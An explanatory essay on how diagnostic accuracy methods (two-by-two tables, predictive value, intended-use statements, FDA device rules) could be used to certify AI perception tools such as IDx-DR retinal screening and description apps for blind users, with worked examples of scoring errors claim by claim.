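# Certifying AI perception tools against human baselines using diagnostic accuracy methods

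## How a diagnostic test is cleared and what an AI perception tool shares with it

An AI perception tool reports what is present in an image, a scene or a sound to a user who acts on the report. Some of these tools are used in medicine. IDx-DR, for example, examines photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and reports whether a person with diabetes should see an eye specialist. Others serve blind people, who point a phone at a shelf, a letter or a street crossing and hear a description of it. In both settings the user usually cannot check the answer by looking, because staff in a family practice rarely have the training to read a retinal photograph and a blind person cannot see what the phone is pointed at.

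So someone else has to do the checking beforehand. Certification is a decision by a regulator or other independent body that a tool meets stated requirements for a stated use. In medicine, the established way to gather evidence for such a decision is a diagnostic accuracy study. Researchers run a test on a group of people, use a better method to find out who has the disease, and count how often the test was right. Since 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has relied on studies of this kind to clear software that assesses retinal images without a doctor looking at them. (Clearance here means any FDA authorization to market a device.) The arithmetic isn't specific to disease, but it is harder to say whether the rest of the method carries over to a tool for blind users.

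### Counting right and wrong answers

An invented app illustrates the counting. A blind user asks for a particular medicine and holds a pack up to the phone's camera, and the app answers that the pack is right or that it is wrong. What the app must detect, called the target condition in diagnostic research, is a wrong pack. Although the user hopes to find the right one, a diagnostic test is meant to detect whatever calls for action, which here is a wrong pack.

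Suppose testers show the app 1,000 packs, of which 200 are wrong. The app flags 190 of the wrong packs. It also flags 80 of the 800 right ones. Four counts hold the whole result, and the FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends that manufacturers report them in a two-by-two table:

| | Wrong pack | Right pack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
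| App flags the pack | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| App passes the pack | 10 | 720 | 730 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cases with the target condition that the tool flags. In the first column, this is 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the tool correctly passes, which is 720 of 800, or 90%. The two should be reported together because a useless tool can score perfectly on either one alone. For example, an app that flagged every pack would have a sensitivity of 100% but a specificity of 0%.

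A user who hears a warning wants to know how likely it is to be right. Neither figure gives that probability, because each is calculated within a column and the user does not know which column the pack is in. The probability has to be calculated along the row. Of 270 flags, 190 were correct, so the predictive value of a flag is about 70%. The predictive value of an all-clear is nearly 99% (720 of 730).

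Predictive value depends on prevalence, the share of all cases that have the target condition. In the test, one pack in five was wrong, because the testers needed plenty of wrong packs to measure sensitivity at all. At home, suppose that only 2% of the packs a user picks up are wrong. Among 10,000 packs, 200 are then wrong, the same number as before, and the app flags 190 of them, also as before. But now there are 9,800 right packs, and the app flags a tenth of those, which makes 980 false warnings where the test had 80. The predictive value of a flag is 190 out of 1,170, about 16%. The general formula gives the same answer:

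predictive value of a flag = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

= (0.95 × 0.02) ÷ (0.95 × 0.02 + 0.10 × 0.98) = 0.019 ÷ 0.117 ≈ 0.16

The software is the same and so are its sensitivity and specificity, yet five warnings in six are now false. To get back to 70% at this prevalence without losing sensitivity, the app would need a specificity of about 99.2%. (The all-clear, meanwhile, has become more trustworthy: it is wrong about once in 900 times.)

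Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that the packs at home resemble the packs in the test. If the testers' wrong packs were mostly boxes of a different color, while real mix-ups involve two strengths of the same tablet, the 95% will not hold at home. The FDA guidance calls this spectrum bias and warns that leaving out difficult cases makes a test look better than it is in actual use. A larger sample of the same easy packs would not correct the bias.

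### The threshold behind a yes or no

Software of this kind typically scores how strongly an image suggests a wrong pack, then flags the pack if the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more wrong packs but also causes more false alarms. The 95% and 90% therefore describe the app at one threshold, and a developer could get other pairs of values by changing it, without retraining the software.

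The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots that range. The vertical axis shows sensitivity, and the horizontal axis shows the share of right packs that the app wrongly flags, which is 1 minus specificity. Each threshold gives one point, and the app as tested is at 10% on the horizontal axis and 95% on the vertical. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the app flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where it flags everything. A tool whose curve followed the diagonal between those corners would flag wrong packs and right packs at the same rate, so its warnings would carry no information. The area under the curve summarizes the range in one number, from 0.5 for the diagonal to 1 for perfect separation. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong pack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen right one.

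The area under the curve is useful to developers for comparing models, but a user works with the tool at a single threshold, so a certifier needs to know how it performs there. It also matters when the developer chose that threshold, because anyone who chooses it after seeing the test results can pick the one that happened to perform best. In *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices*, the FDA statisticians Chen, Lu and Simonetti (2023) therefore advise developers to lock the algorithm before anyone collects or unmasks the test data. Sounderajah, Guni, Liu and colleagues (2025) set out the current reporting standard for such studies in *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*. *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*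 requires researchers to report their cut-offs and say which of them they fixed in advance.

### The tool, the reference standard and the human baseline

Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which 200 packs were wrong. That knowledge comes from the reference standard, the best available way of establishing the right answer for a test case without using the tool under test. For the medicine packs, someone with the packaging records might carefully identify every pack. Reference standards contain errors, but their answers count as correct in the two-by-two table.

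A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same cases as the tool. Sighted volunteers, for example, could look at the same 1,000 packs, and they would miss some wrong ones and reject some right ones. Their answers would be scored against the same reference standard, in a separate two-by-two table. Readers often confuse the baseline with the reference standard, which is easy to do in medicine because doctors can supply either. A panel of specialists with the best equipment may provide the right answers, while ordinary practitioners doing their normal work provide the baseline. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, for instance, compares EyeArt, a retinal screening system, with ophthalmologists' own examinations through dilated pupils.

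A study that has people's answers but no reference standard can measure only agreement. Under the FDA guidance, the manufacturer should not use the terms sensitivity and specificity for such a comparison, since two tests can agree and both be wrong. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* (2025) compared EyeArt with ophthalmologists using kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.92 for right eyes and 0.95 for left eyes on whether a patient had the disease, but 0.65 and 0.69 on how severe it was. In nearly all the severity disagreements, the software gave the more severe grade. The study describes this as the software overestimating severity. It may have done so, but the results would also look like this if the doctors were missing signs of disease, and the comparison alone cannot show which happened.

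### One clearance in full: IDx-DR

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina from diabetes, is the main cause of blindness among working-age adults in the United States. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients keep to the recommended schedule of eye examinations. The company IDx built its software so that family practices could screen patients on site. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the trial that led to the software's clearance.

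The trial enrolled 900 adults with diabetes, none previously diagnosed with retinopathy, at ten primary care sites between January and July 2017. The target condition was "more than mild" retinopathy, defined as level 35 or higher on a long-established severity scale, or swelling at the center of the retina, in at least one eye. Existing staff at each site took the photographs. They had to attest that they had never photographed an eye before, and then had four hours of training. They took two pictures of each eye, and the software checked the quality within seconds and prompted a retake if necessary. After three failed attempts, they widened the patient's pupils with drops and could try three more times.

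Later in the same visit, each participant had stereoscopic images and a cross-sectional scan taken by a certified ophthalmic photographer using a different camera. The stereoscopic images covered more than twice as much of the retina as the software's images. They went with the scan to the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had graded images for many earlier drug trials. Three experienced readers graded the photographs without seeing the software's answer, and the majority decided. This was the reference standard, and it relied on plainly better equipment than the software had.

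IDx paid for the trial, so the design had to keep the company from influencing the results. An outside contractor locked the software before enrollment began, held all results in escrow and did any maintenance itself. The goals, which IDx had discussed with the FDA, were 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity.

Of the 900 people, 892 completed all procedures. The reading center had no complete grade for 40 of them, and the software could not get a usable image from another 33. The software gave a usable answer for the remaining 819, who were 96.1% of the people the reading center could grade. The reading center found the condition in 198 of the 819, and the software flagged 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87.4%. The software passed 556 of the 621 people without the condition, a specificity of 89.5%. The headline figures of 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity come from a statistical model.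 The model corrects specificity because the organizers deliberately recruited people with poorly controlled blood sugar partway through the trial to find enough cases.

Both results beat their goals, and on that basis the trial succeeded. But the true sensitivity could still be somewhat below the 85% goal, because the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that the data can support, runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. The thresholds in the formal statistical test were lower than the goals, at 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity. The difference hardly matters for specificity, since its whole confidence interval lies above the 82.5% goal.

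Chen and colleagues point out that software can improve its measured accuracy by giving no result on hard cases, and they suggest recounting every such refusal as an error. Ten of the 33 people without a usable image had the condition. Counting them as misses gives a sensitivity of 173 of 208, or 83%, which is below the goal. This is harsh for this device, because the labeling instructs the practice to retest or refer anyone who gets no result. It would be fair for a tool whose user has no alternative when it gives no result.

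The trial did not measure doctors' performance on these patients. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists examining the eye directly had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% against the same grading scale. Those studies involved different patients, however, and the wide spread in their results is a reason for caution. The trial supports the claim that IDx-DR met fixed goals against a reading center, but not that it is as good as an eye doctor or better.

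It does show how much software's performance can differ between a laboratory and a clinic. An almost identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a standard set of images. The investigators attributed the ten-point drop to a stricter reference standard, ordinary staff operating the camera, and the use of patients as they arrived rather than a curated collection. All three differences would also apply to a tool for blind users.

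The FDA granted the request in April 2018 through its De Novo route, which is for kinds of device with no predecessor on the market. Its decision summary, available in full on Innolitics' *IDx-DR* page, also gives predictive values of 72.7% for a flag and 95.7% for an all-clear, along with the agency's reasons for accepting the remaining errors. Retinopathy progresses slowly, so a later screening may catch what this one missed, and a false alarm sends the patient to an eye examination that guidelines recommend every year anyway. These are good reasons for retinopathy, but they would not apply to an error that leads someone to take the wrong tablet.

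### The same template eight years later

IDx-DR set a pattern that later products have followed closely. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) is the newest full account and covers three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS. The FDA had already cleared AEYE-DS for a desktop camera in 2022 and for a handheld one in 2024. The target condition is the same as for IDx-DR, the operators were again novices, and three masked readers at an independent center again determined the correct diagnosis by majority vote. The goals were 82% sensitivity and 87% specificity. AEYE-DS needs one photograph of each eye instead of two, and about nine in ten participants completed the test without eye drops, compared with three in four in the IDx-DR trial.

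| Study | Camera | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Specificity (95% interval) | Predictive value of a flag | Usable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | Desktop | 87% (82–91%) | 91% (88–93%) | 73% | 96% |
| AEYE-1 | Desktop | 93% (83–97%) | 91% (88–94%) | 60% | 99% |
| AEYE-2 | Handheld | 92% (79–97%) | 94% (90–96%) | 68% | 99% |
| AEYE-3 | Handheld | 93% (80–97%) | 89% (85–92%) | 53% | 99% |

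AEYE-DS has higher sensitivity than IDx-DR in every study but lower predictive values, meaning that its flags are less often right. Prevalence explains much of the difference. About 24% of the people in the IDx-DR analysis had the condition, partly because the study deliberately recruited high-risk patients, compared with 12.3% in AEYE-1. With IDx-DR's own error rates and a prevalence of 12.3%, the formula above gives a predictive value of about 54% for its flag, down from 73% and below AEYE-1's 60%.

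Dvey-Aharon and colleagues, several of whom work for the manufacturer, present their 93% sensitivity as an advance over IDx-DR's 87%. It may be one, but the percentages for AEYE-1 work out to 53 detected cases out of 57, and with so few cases the confidence interval overlaps most of IDx-DR's. In both handheld studies, the interval for sensitivity extends below the 82% goal. The two systems were also tested on different patients, and Chen and colleagues call testing on the same patients the key to a fair comparison, since one group can be harder than another. The title's "over 1,200 patients" counts some people twice, because AEYE-2 consisted of 317 people from AEYE-1 whom the operators photographed again. The number of separate people is closer to 900.

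### What a perception tool may lack

The IDx-DR decision led to a rule for all software of its type, section 886.1100 of the US device regulations (eCFR, *Subpart B—Diagnostic Devices*). Manufacturers must report sensitivity, specificity and both predictive values, with confidence intervals, from testing under the expected conditions of use. They must also provide a training program for operators and a protocol for deciding when a software change is big enough to affect safety or effectiveness. These requirements are sensible, but they rest on several assumptions about the product that may not hold for a perception tool.

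A diagnostic test looks for a single defined condition. More-than-mild retinopathy was defined on a recognized scale long before anyone wrote software to detect it. The request "Tell me what's in front of me" has no comparable definition. An app that describes a kitchen might name the kettle correctly, put the knife on the wrong side of the board and leave out the pan handle sticking over the edge, and it is not obvious which cell of the two-by-two table that description belongs in. The medicine-pack app avoids this problem only because its question is so narrow.

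Retinal software's output also comes from a fixed list. According to Retinal Physician's *FDA Approves First AI Device to Detect Diabetic Retinopathy*, IDx-DR gives one of two results for a usable image, each with an instruction either to refer the patient to an eye care professional or to screen again in 12 months. If the image is not good enough, the operator gets a message saying so. An app that writes a new sentence each time has no such list, and two accurate descriptions of the same room may share very few words.

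An AI perception tool also differs from IDx-DR in who operates the camera. IDx-DR's operators were beginners, but they were sighted, had been trained, and used one specified model of camera. The company showed in a separate study that the operator made little difference. Staff put 24 people through the whole procedure ten times each, with three operators and two cameras, and for 23 of them every usable result was the same. A blind person using a perception tool operates the camera themselves, possibly with no training. They have to frame a pack they can't see, perhaps with its label facing away, using their own phone in whatever light the room has.

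Finally, the retinal software doesn't change between submissions. When IDx moved from version 2.0 to version 2.3, it submitted results comparing the two to the FDA. Innolitics lists a sensitivity of 87.4% for the old version and 87.7% for the new. The maker of a phone app, by contrast, may be able to replace its model overnight, and the 95% and 90% would then describe a version no longer in use.

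## Stating what the tool is certified to do

Regulators certify a claim about what a product does, for whom and under what conditions. The model inside an app can change overnight, but testing each new version and publishing its score would not replace that claim, because a model's accuracy depends on how it is used. The medicine-pack app's 95% sensitivity applies to packs held up to a phone one at a time. The same model would probably do better in a pharmacy with a fixed camera and good lighting, and its accuracy on loose tablets can't be estimated from that study.

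The FDA took this position in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI, which composes its output instead of choosing from a list. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) quotes the agency as saying that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". The agency would evaluate the finished product as users receive it, not the general-purpose foundation model underneath. The law firm Wilson Sonsini gives the practical reason, which is that two apps built on the same model can differ in accuracy because the developer's prompts, guardrails and user interface all affect performance.

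The rule for retinal software already works this way. Under the eCFR text, a manufacturer's clinical data must support the stated uses, and the label must warn against screening for any other disease. A photograph of the retina can also show signs of glaucoma, but clearance for diabetic retinopathy does not show how well the software would find them.

### The parts of an intended-use statement

The claim takes the form of an intended-use statement, which has six parts. Each of them decides something about the test.

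| Part | For IDx-DR | What it decides about the test |
|---|---|---|
| User | Primary care staff | Who operates the tool |
| Input | Photographs of both eyes from one specified camera | Which cases and equipment the testers need |
| Place | Primary care practices | The conditions of testing and the expected prevalence |
| Question answered | Does this adult with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy? | The target condition |
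| Action that follows | Refer to a specialist, or screen again in 12 months | How much harm each kind of error does |
| Excluded uses | Screening for other diseases | What the testers may leave out |

A statement for the invented medicine-pack app could read:

> The app is for blind and partially sighted adults who manage their own medicines at home. The user names a medicine and its strength, then holds one pack, in its original box, up to the camera of a supported phone in ordinary room light. The app reports whether the pack is the one named. If the app reports a match, the user opens the pack. If it reports a mismatch or gives no answer, the user puts the pack aside or asks a sighted person. The app does not identify loose tablets, read expiry dates or advise on doses.

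Small changes to this wording would change the results. Suppose a user asks for 5 mg tablets but picks up the 10 mg box, and the app passes it. Under the statement above, that is a missed wrong pack. If the maker deleted "and its strength", the same pass would be a correct answer, because the medicine is the right one. The maker could therefore raise the app's measured sensitivity without changing the software.

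Exclusions need the same scrutiny. If someone has put tablets back in the wrong box, the app may identify the box correctly and the user will still swallow the wrong tablet, even though the statement excludes that case. An exclusion also protects people only if they can tell when it applies. A blind person may not know when a room is too dark for a photograph, so the condition "in ordinary room light" is little use unless the app can detect poor light and decline to answer, which a certifier can test.

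Makers of aids for blind people have written bounded claims before. The BrainPort V100, which the FDA cleared in 2015, turns a camera image into a pattern of electrical stimulation on the tongue. Innolitics' *K152851* page lists its use as helping profoundly blind people with orientation, mobility and object recognition, in addition to aids such as a white cane or guide dog. Because the device is meant to be used with other aids, the company did not have to claim that anyone could cross a room safely with it alone. "Object recognition" is still broad because it doesn't specify which objects.

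### Why "describes your surroundings" cannot be tested

Suppose a maker claims only that its app "describes your surroundings". A tester couldn't tell from this claim which surroundings to use. Tidy living rooms in daylight would fit it, and so would railway platforms at night, where the app might do far worse. The claim also includes no target condition, so the tester couldn't calculate prevalence or predictive value. And it leaves out what the user will do with the description, so the tester couldn't judge how serious an omission is. Leaving out a rug matters little to someone who wants to know what color the walls are, but a good deal to someone about to walk across the room.

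More data would not solve this. Even if the maker tested the app on 100,000 scenes, nobody could say whether those were the right scenes to test.

The FDA recognizes part of the problem. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists uncertainty about the limits of intended use among the risks the agency sees in generative devices. The agency suggests testing a sample of competencies, roughly as medical boards examine doctors. Adrienne Lenz, a device regulation specialist, objects that this is the wrong place to start. Manufacturers normally derive pass marks from a product's design requirements, and Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that the FDA has not discussed how to write those requirements for a product with such varied outputs. Her objection seems right, especially for description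 apps, whose makers often have no narrower purpose in mind.

One option is to certify particular functions, such as reading the route number on the front of a stationary bus, in daylight, from up to ten meters. That claim is specific enough to test now. A general app might have a dozen certified functions and leave everything else uncertified. But users would hear the same confident voice for certified and uncertified answers, so the app would have to make clear which ones the certificate covers.

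### How independently the tool acts, and how bad an error is

A precise claim makes testing possible, but a certifier also has to decide how much testing to require. The FDA's August discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, offers a way to think about this. It rates each function of a device by how independently the function acts and how much harm could follow if someone relies on a wrong output.

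The first axis has four positions, which the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), sets out with the agency's examples:

- Information that does not direct action, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease.
- Information that directs action, such as a strongly worded recommendation to seek emergency care.
- Action under a health professional's supervision.
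- Fully autonomous action.

The second axis runs from limited to severe harm. It is separate from the first because a tool that only gives information can still be dangerous. According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice on using hydrocortisone for poison ivy low on the grid and advice on adjusting a long-acting insulin dose high. Likewise, software that prescribed antibiotics on its own for a confirmed throat infection would carry less risk than software that started clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

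The FDA judges the first axis by what an output does, whatever its wording. In *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the law firm Hall Render says that an answer becomes more directive as it gets more specific and personal, even if it never contains the word "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. By the same reasoning, ending every answer with "please check with a sighted person" would not make the medicine-pack app less directive.

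Three tools show how the grid works. IDx-DR is not generative, so the paper does not formally cover it, but both questions still apply. Its instruction to refer or rescreen is information that directs action. One could place it further along, since the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as taking action and no doctor reviews the image. The harm from an error is moderate, because retinopathy progresses slowly.

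The medicine-pack app also directs action, and does so more immediately, because a user who hears "right pack" opens the pack. The harm from a mistake depends on the medicine. Confusing two antacids hardly matters, but confusing two strengths of a blood thinner could put someone in the hospital. Since the intended-use statement covers every medicine in the house, the app belongs near the severe end.

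A general description app has no fixed risk rating. It can say "There is a blue sofa on your left" and, within a minute, "The road is clear." Neither is an instruction. The first could do little harm, but a person at the curb will step into the road on hearing the second. To get a lower rating, the maker has to exclude road crossings from the claim, and the app must not describe them in a way that invites someone to cross.

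### When the user cannot check the answer

The FDA is considering whether functions carry more risk when they are meant for patients rather than professionals, because patients may be less able to judge whether an output is reliable. Crowell & Moring note that the agency may also rate functions that only report a measurement higher for potential harm, even though they don't direct any action, because users often cannot verify where the number came from.

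The agency has medical knowledge in mind here. A patient may read a wrong dose on a screen without knowing that it is wrong. A blind person with a medicine box may know exactly what the label should say but be unable to read it. The argument for a higher rating is at least as strong in that case, because no explanation on the screen will help. Touch can help a little if the boxes differ in size, but it can't distinguish two strengths of the same tablet in identical boxes.

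This also shows that the first axis can understate risk when users can't check the tool's output. Lenz likens the grid to ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. On that reading, a tool that only informs is safer because a person can catch its errors before they cause harm. A person with no other source of information can't catch many of them, so for a blind user alone at home, an error in an "informational" answer may lead to harm almost as directly as an error in an automatic action.

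### Who has to certify what today

In the United States, the FDA can require evidence only for software that meets the legal definition of a medical device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) describes three classes of device, from class I (low risk) to class III (high risk). Most AI devices so far are in class II. Their makers usually take the 510(k) route, showing that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, including in its intended use. A novel product of low or moderate risk can take the De Novo route, as IDx-DR did. Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route, which requires clinical evidence. The FDA has authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices.

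Sources disagree on whether any of them uses generative AI. The Congressional Research Service found no sign that any did as of June 2026. Innolitics, which sells help with FDA submissions, counts an UpDoc product that the agency cleared in December 2025, but describes it as a conversational front end to a fixed protocol. If that description is right, the FDA cleared a narrow function that happens to use a language model, which is consistent with certifying the claim.

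Congress has excluded several kinds of software from the definition of a device, including administrative tools, patient records, products that only encourage a healthy lifestyle, and some software that supports clinical decisions. *What FDA Guidance Means For The Future Of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) explains that clinical decision software is excluded only if it does not analyze medical images and makes recommendations to health professionals who can independently review the basis for them. Retinal software fails the first condition, and an app for blind users fails the second because its users are not acting as health professionals.

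General description apps are not on the list of exclusions, but that does not make them devices. The closest FDA category is the electronic vision aid. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Electronic vision aid* entry defines this as a powered device with a sensor that turns images of objects into sounds or touch signals for people with impaired vision. A phone running a description app comes close to that, but the definition dates from 1990 and mentions neither phones nor software, so it is unclear whether the FDA would apply it to an app people download onto their own phones.

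Whether description apps count as devices may make little difference for certification, because either way no one has to show the FDA how accurate a general description app is before selling it. If the apps are not devices, the FDA has no authority over them. If they are electronic vision aids, they are in class I and exempt from premarket notification, although their makers must register with the agency and follow its manufacturing quality rules (FDA, *Product Classification*).

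Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the exemption does not apply, and a maker must notify the FDA, if the product has a different intended use from others in its category or relies on a different fundamental technology. The FDA could decide that a model that writes sentences differs fundamentally from older vision aids, or that confirming a medicine is a different use from describing objects. The second decision would give makers a reason to keep their claims vague. The maker of the medicine-pack app, which wrote a claim precise enough to test, may need clearance, while a rival that promises only to describe surroundings does not, even though customers will use both apps on the same medicine boxes.

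Forthcoming FDA guidance may not settle this. In January 2025, the agency issued a draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), on what makers of AI devices should submit and how they should manage changes. For fiscal 2026, it planned to finalize the draft only if resources allowed. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that on October 1, 2026, the agency moved the draft to its top priorities for fiscal 2027, along with a first draft of guidance on generative AI.

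The August discussion paper changes no policy. The law firm Covington notes in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the two-axis grid does not determine whether a function is a device or which class it would be in, the two things the maker of a description app would most like to know. The FDA has received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI* report, and commenters disagree widely about what the agency should do.

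The European Union's AI Act will impose duties on the makers of systems it classes as high-risk. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed those duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. Even if a description app counts as high-risk, which the amendment does not settle, its maker has none of those duties before December 2027.

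## Sorting errors into types

The medicine-pack app can be wrong in two ways. If it passes a wrong pack (a false negative), the user may swallow the wrong tablet. If it flags a correct pack (a false positive), the user may take the dose late or not at all. A single false alarm is usually a nuisance. But most of the app's warnings at home are false, and someone who has heard enough of them may start opening packs despite the warnings, which can lead to the same harm as a miss.

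Two types of error are enough when the app answers one yes-or-no question. They can also cover a more complicated scene if the tester breaks it into several such questions.

### Yes-or-no questions about a street

*Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision* (Valls, Tyrakowski and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models with human annotators at identifying street hazards. The annotators looked at nearly 4,900 images from 89 cities and answered eight main questions about each, such as whether there were stairs on the path or a vehicle within ten meters. Five visual question-answering models answered the same questions. Each model answer can be sorted into a two-by-two table against the human answer.

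| Model | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy (all answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | 55.9% | 52.1% | 53.2% |
| LLaVA | 40.3% | 87.1% | 74.4% |
| InstructBLIP | 55.8% | 94.7% | 84.1% |
| Qwen-VL | 72.5% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma-4 | 80.5% | 83.0% | 82.3% |
| Always answering "no" | 0% | 100% | 72.9% |

InstructBLIP, a 2023 model, had the highest accuracy but missed 44% of the hazards. ViLT, from 2021, found about as many hazards but raised a false alarm in nearly half of the hazard-free cases. Accuracy is a poor guide here because 73% of the correct answers are "no", so a program that always answered "no" would be more accurate than ViLT and nearly as accurate as LLaVA. Gemma-4, the newest of the five, had the best balance between misses and false alarms but still missed a fifth of the hazards.

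The pooled figures also don't show the large differences between hazards. Gemma-4 recognized 98% of crowded scenes but only 54% of street crossings. Qwen-VL found 92% of construction zones, but it also reported construction in about 6% of the images that had none. Since only 2% of the images contained construction, roughly three in four of its construction warnings were false.

This method tests a model only on the questions someone thought to ask. A model that correctly answers "Are there stairs?" might still leave the stairs out when a user asks it to describe the street.

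### Where two types stop being enough

Take the imagined kitchen from earlier, with a few more objects on the counter. A kettle stands at the back with a chopping board in front of it, and a knife lies to the right of the board. There is a bottle of bleach by the sink, and a pan on the stove has its handle sticking out over the edge. A blind user asks a description app what is there, and it answers:

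> A kettle is at the back of the counter, with a chopping board in front of it. There is a knife to the left of the board, a bottle of vinegar by the sink and a glass near the kettle. The stove is off, so you can safely reach across it.

| Claim | Verdict | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle at the back | Right | |
| Chopping board in front of it | Right | |
| Knife to the left of the board | Wrong | Wrong location |
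| Bottle of vinegar by the sink | Wrong | Wrong identity |
| Glass near the kettle | Wrong | Invention |
| The stove is off | Unsupported: the controls are out of view | Unjustified inference |
| You can safely reach across it | Wrong | Unsafe advice |
| (Nothing about the pan handle) | Missing | Omission |

Labeling all of these "false" would discard most of the information a certifier wants. The user would lose a few seconds searching for the invented glass, whereas the bleach could end up in the food. The user also may not notice the mistake in time. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) cites an earlier study in which blind and low-vision participants caught only half of an object recognizer's errors on common food items. The claim about the stove may even be true, but only by luck, because the app had no view of the controls.

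### Scoring a description claim by claim

The tester can still use diagnostic measures by splitting the description into single claims, as in the table. *Beyond Precision* (2026), a paper on long answers from language models, defines factual precision as how far evidence supports the claims in an answer, and factual recall as how far the answer covers the facts that matter. Two of the app's seven claims are right, so its precision is 29%. It correctly conveyed two of the five facts about the counter, so its recall is 40%.

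Recall is sensitivity applied to facts. Precision corresponds to predictive value because it is the probability that a claim the user hears is right. Specificity has no counterpart because it would require counting everything that was not on the counter and that the app correctly left out. Hoss (2023), in *Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects*, noted the same gap in automated driving, where testers compare a car's list of detected objects with a reference list.

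Precision and recall should be reported together, as should sensitivity and specificity, because one can be high while the other is low. An app whose only output was "There is a kettle at the back of the counter" would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 20%.

A wordy app can improve both scores without becoming more useful. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) points out that verbose models cover more of a target list because they say more. Extra true claims also raise precision. If the kitchen app correctly added that the tiles were white, the wall cream and the towel blue, its precision would rise from 29% to 50%, but it would still make every dangerous claim. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) avoids this problem by counting invented claims per image instead of calculating their share of all claims. Certification seems to need that count alongside precision, because the user hears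 the errors no matter how many true remarks surround them.

*ClaimDiff-RL* also treats a claim as harmless if the image neither confirms nor refutes it, so its count is a conservative estimate of unsupported content. For example, "The stove is off" would not count as an error if the image didn't show whether the stove was on. A certifier should probably count such claims as errors when a user might rely on them for safety.

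Assessors also need to fix the list of required facts before they hear the description. Otherwise, they could easily decide afterwards that the pan handle was not so important. For *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a set of Google benchmarks for factual accuracy, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had people write the facts for each image question in advance and mark the essential ones. A response counts as accurate only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. One response about a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it described the artist's signature as white letters on the mural, when it was in black letters below it.

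The benchmark is strict about even a trivial contradiction but more lenient about omissions. When Cheng and colleagues checked their automated judge against people, they set the threshold for coverage at half of the essential facts. By that measure, a kitchen description that left out only the pan handle would pass easily. A certifier should count the omission of any fact on its essential list as a failure.

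Their results also show why the two verdicts should stay separate. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, both since superseded, scored similarly overall (46.9% and 44.1%). But Gemini covered the essential facts more often (67.7% against 59.9%), while GPT-5 more often avoided contradictions (64.7% against 58.8%). The better choice for a blind user would depend on whether omissions or false statements did more harm in the task.

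Some scoring rules are hard to settle. Hoss observes that a detected but misclassified object can count as one error or as two. The kitchen scoring counts the bleach as two, because the app missed the bleach, which lowers recall, and reported vinegar that was not there, which lowers precision. Testers must also decide how far off a location can be. One driving benchmark accepts a match within two meters, which would be far too loose for a knife.

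The scores also depend on how assessors split a description into separate claims. If they scored "there is a knife" and "it is to the left of the board" separately, precision would be three out of eight (38%) and recall three out of six (50%) for the same description. Hoss concludes that nobody can define true and false detections with complete objectivity, partly because people have to label the reference data. The checklist instead calls for testers to publish their rules, such as how they treat hidden objects, which areas they exclude and how they match objects. A certifier can't compare two makers' scores without those rules.

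### What a list of error types lets a certifier decide

The most relevant list of error types is in *VIABLE* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI models can judge the answers of assistance tools for blind people. The list has twelve types in four groups.

| Group | Failure types |
|---|---|
| Perception | Wrong object or attribute; wrong position; misread text or missed detail; omitted evidence |
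| Cognition | Missing or misordered step; unjustified inference; self-contradiction |
| Action | Safety violation; guidance too vague to act on; failure to ask for a better image |
| Interaction | Redundant output; answer cut off |

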